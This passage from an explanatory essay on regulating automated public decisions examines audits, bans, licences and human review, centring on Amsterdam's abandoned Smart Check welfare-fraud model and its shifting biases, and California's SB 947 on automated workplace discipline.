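AI Now objects mainly to broad audits that companies can define for themselves. It credits outside audits such as Gender Shades with building public pressure, and it prefers inspections like the Australian regulator's examination of Trivago, in which officials checked whether the company had broken a clear rule.

### Who chose the goal?

A newer proposal would keep audits but broaden what they examine. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) call audits necessary, but warn that an audit that begins after an institution has chosen its objective may "certify an unequal policy with impressive technical documentation". They call this "bias laundering", which can happen without anyone intending it: officials make a political choice, engineers turn it into a technical target, and the public receives it with an auditor's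 approval.

They want every audit of an important system to answer four questions:

1. Who defined the problem, what alternatives did they consider, and what would happen without automation?
2. Who controls the data, the model and the contracts, and could the institution stop using the system without losing essential services?
3. Who gets the benefits and savings, and who bears the cost of errors, delays and appeals?
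4. Who can contest a decision and get it corrected?

Their main example is the hospital algorithm that predicted patients' costs. To answer the first question, its designers would have had to justify using cost as a measure of medical need, which would have been hard. Asking the third could reveal that a system saves an agency money by making claimants do more paperwork.

Ragnedda and Ruiu would add these questions to existing impact assessments and purchasing reviews, which would require no new regulator. This makes the proposal cheap, but it also lets an institution answer all four questions honestly and still carry on with the system. They also want affected communities to influence a system's goals before launch, and Amsterdam tried something close to this.

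### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can refer the application to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, describes Smart Check, a model the city began to design in 2019 to take over the caseworkers' first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors, save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

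Amsterdam took far more care than the authorities behind the Dutch childcare scandal. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, trained it on 3,400 past investigations and limited it to 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postal codes because they can indicate ethnicity. It also hired Deloitte and consulted its own data protection officer and the city's Personal Data Commission, who all approved. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists assessments of the effects on privacy and human rights. It also describes a procedure in which one employee would check each flag from the model, a second would investigate and a third would decide on the benefit.

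City staff first presented the plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member body of welfare recipients and their advocates. Its members persuaded staff to use fewer variables and drop age, but in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate. The council somewhat overstated its case by citing the 3% figure, because the model looked for all significant errors, which are more common than fraud, though honest mistakes are a weaker reason than fraud to search someone's home.

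The city continued, and in May 2022 it ran the first version of the model on recent applications. Experts then reinvestigated the applications it had flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives that version's results by nationality.

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
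| Share of all applicants flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western nationality.

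To correct this, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases with real problems counted less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more if the applicant had a Western one. They did the opposite for cases without problems. The gap almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the correction made the model less fair to full-time parents, a group the city had not checked.

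In a pilot lasting several months in 2023, the city used the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The bias returned, but in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations, although the city had built it to reduce them, and it was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The comparison with caseworkers is less certain than the other results because published accounts disagree about whether staff screened the same applications during the pilot.

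The model probably flagged too many people for investigation because its training data overrepresented problem cases. More than half of the past cases in that data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have corrected the excess by raising the score needed for a flag. Nobody has fully explained why the bias reversed.

The project's manager wanted about another year to improve the model. Instead, Rutger Groot Wassink, the elected official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify such a biased algorithm. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

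### What each side can take from Amsterdam

People who favour audits can point out that testing worked in Amsterdam. The city found the first bias before the model affected anybody, found the second during a limited pilot, and withdrew the model. This supports their argument that a government does not have to choose between auditing a system and abandoning it, because an audit can lead to abandonment. Testing led to withdrawal in Amsterdam because the city had decided beforehand what would count as failure and an elected official was willing to act on the result. An auditor whose contract covers only a model's accuracy may never get to recommend withdrawal.

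Critics can point out that the Participation Council recommended stopping 20 months earlier. For most of that time, good test results gave officials the kind of comfort Power described and a reason to continue. The manager said of the corrected model, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process." The city offered the public the same comfort by stating in its register that the model treated almost all groups more equally than the existing process and chose cases better than staff did. The pilot contradicted both statements, but they were still in the register in September 2025, even though the entry marked the tool as out of use.

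Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that the bias tests could never be complete. A model might treat migrants fairly overall and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain areas. He also asked why the city did not build software to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. An institution asking Ragnedda and Ruiu's first question should consider such alternatives.

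The Participation Council could improve the model but could not stop it, and city councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. In January 2024 Amsterdam City Council abolished the Participation Council, saying an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly (Amsterdam City Council, 2024). So even if an audit identifies who can contest a system's purpose, the institution may be able to remove them.

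### Does a restriction need an audit first?

Supporters of audits reply that governments need evidence before they restrict a system, and that outside auditors have often supplied it. Global Witness's tests, for example, led two equality bodies to rule against Facebook's job advertising. Rotterdam's model for detecting welfare fraud is a less certain example. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes write that the city dropped the model in 2023 after Lighthouse Reports exposed its bias against migrant mothers. But Rotterdam had already suspended it in 2021, so the investigation cannot have been the only cause.

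They also argue that Rotterdam could have found the problem before using the model, by looking at its categories and at how Dutch welfare policy had treated women and migrants in the past. This would have required a historian or a social worker more than a statistician. Courts can also act without measuring a system's errors. Human Rights Watch's *Dutch Ruling a Victory for Rights of the Poor* (2020) reported that a court had, on privacy grounds, ordered the Dutch government to stop using SyRI, which linked people's records to look for fraud.

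Whether a restriction needs an audit therefore depends on the objection. Someone who says that a tool discriminates has to show how it treats different groups, but someone who objects to the state giving every welfare applicant a suspicion score does not, because even a model that treated all groups equally would still produce those scores.

### What happens after a ban?

Amsterdam went back to caseworkers when it abandoned Smart Check. Its own tests had shown that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked journalists why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The city promised a report on human bias but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

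This is a good objection to abandoning a tool and then doing nothing, but it does not show that the city should have kept a model that was also biased, led to more investigations and cost extra. The city could test caseworkers' decisions every year, as it tested the model's. It knew about the caseworkers' bias only because the project had compared the model with them, so an audit can be useful even when the software it tests fails.

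The objection is weaker where nobody needs to make the decision. A city that pays welfare has to check some applications, so a ban on software leaves that job to people. An employer does not have to judge its workers' emotions, so it can respond to a ban by no longer making those judgements. In September 2026 California banned AI surveillance tools that infer employees' emotional states or collect data from their nervous systems, except to ensure safety. Tobey and colleagues describe the terms, and the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists the bill, AB 1883, as signed.

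Governments can also restrict a system without banning it. Pulitzer Center reports that Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that audits government systems, would allow profiling of welfare recipients only under strict conditions and without characteristics such as gender. Amnesty International opposes any use of AI for such decisions. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, finds the question difficult. She thinks it is almost impossible to rule out discrimination in an algorithm, partly because people can establish it only after it has happened, and suggests that governments might do better to prevent fraud in the first place.

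### Bans, licences, liability and human review

Audits are one of several ways to control automated decisions, and each prevents different harms.

| Remedy | What it can prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | All harm from the banned use, even harm that nobody can measure | People may replace the tool with something equally bad |
| Licence before use | Faults that appear in tests before launch | Faults may appear only in real use |
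| Liability after harm | Later harm, if companies fear having to pay | Victims may not know about the harm or be able to prove it |
| Required human review | Individual mistakes that a reviewer recognises | Reviewers may defer to the software, and cannot see patterns across cases |
| Audit | Faults the auditor looks for, if somebody then acts | The system's purpose may be the problem |

A ban suits uses that would be wrong even if the software made no mistakes, but it also stops any good uses. No auditor has to judge whether the software is fair, though inspectors may still have to check that companies obey the ban.

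A licensing system would require a company to satisfy an authority before using a tool, which would move the burden of proof from the public to the company. The EU's conformity assessments are similar but mostly leave the judgement to the provider. Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably have earned a licence in early 2023, which shows the weakness of relying on tests before launch. A licence that expired after a few months unless live results were good would have caught the problem.

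Liability does not require anyone to predict a fault, and it can compensate the people harmed. It works poorly when those people cannot see what happened, as with rejected job applicants. Human review can also weaken liability, because a developer may blame the person who accepted the software's advice. California legislators passed AB 2575 in 2026 to block this defence for software that advises on patients' care.

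### Human review under California's SB 947

California's "No Robo Bosses Act", SB 947, is a detailed attempt to require human review. Tobey and colleagues note that Governor Newsom vetoed a different version in 2025. He signed this one on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) forbids employers to rely solely on an automated decision system when they discipline or dismiss an employee. If an employer relies primarily on one:

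- a person must corroborate the software's output, and the employer cannot use the output if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading;
- the employer must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on software and that a person reviewed the decision;
- the employee can ask for a meaningful description of the personal data the software used.

The law also bans employers outright from using such software to infer an employee's race, religion or other protected status, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then act against them for it.

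A reviewer can catch a mistake in one person's record that a yearly audit of group results would miss. But the law lets the reviewer corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a woman because her scanner logged too few items, but the scanner was broken. A reviewer who checks only the scanner's log will find the same low number and confirm the dismissal, when talking to her supervisor might have revealed the fault. The law lists supervisors' evaluations and witness interviews as possible evidence, but does not require either.

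The AI Now Institute considers human review typically superficial because people tend to defer to software, and warns that such review can help managers avoid responsibility. Similarly, the UK regulator found that employers often let recruitment software decide without realising it. SB 947 deals with part of this problem. If the state sues an employer and shows that the employer used software in a dismissal, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules.

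Employees cannot enforce the law themselves, so enforcement falls to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. Successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed a worker's right to sue and replaced a right to 12 months of personal data with a right to a description. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which is small compared with the loss of a job, although a court can also award punitive damages. The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition and complained of "overly broad definitions or undefined standards", according to WilmerHale. The complaint has some merit, because the law does not define when an employer relies "primarily" on software. New York's experience suggests that employers will read such a word narrowly.

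The law also does not cover hiring, so it would not help the applicants in *Mobley v. Workday*. Nor does it require anyone to compare dismissals by race, sex or age. A reviewer who sees one case at a time could approve each dismissal for a plausible reason and not notice if the software recommended dismissing older workers twice as often as younger ones. The Labor Commissioner would have to examine an employer's records across many cases to find such a pattern, or to learn whether reviewers ever reject the software's recommendations.
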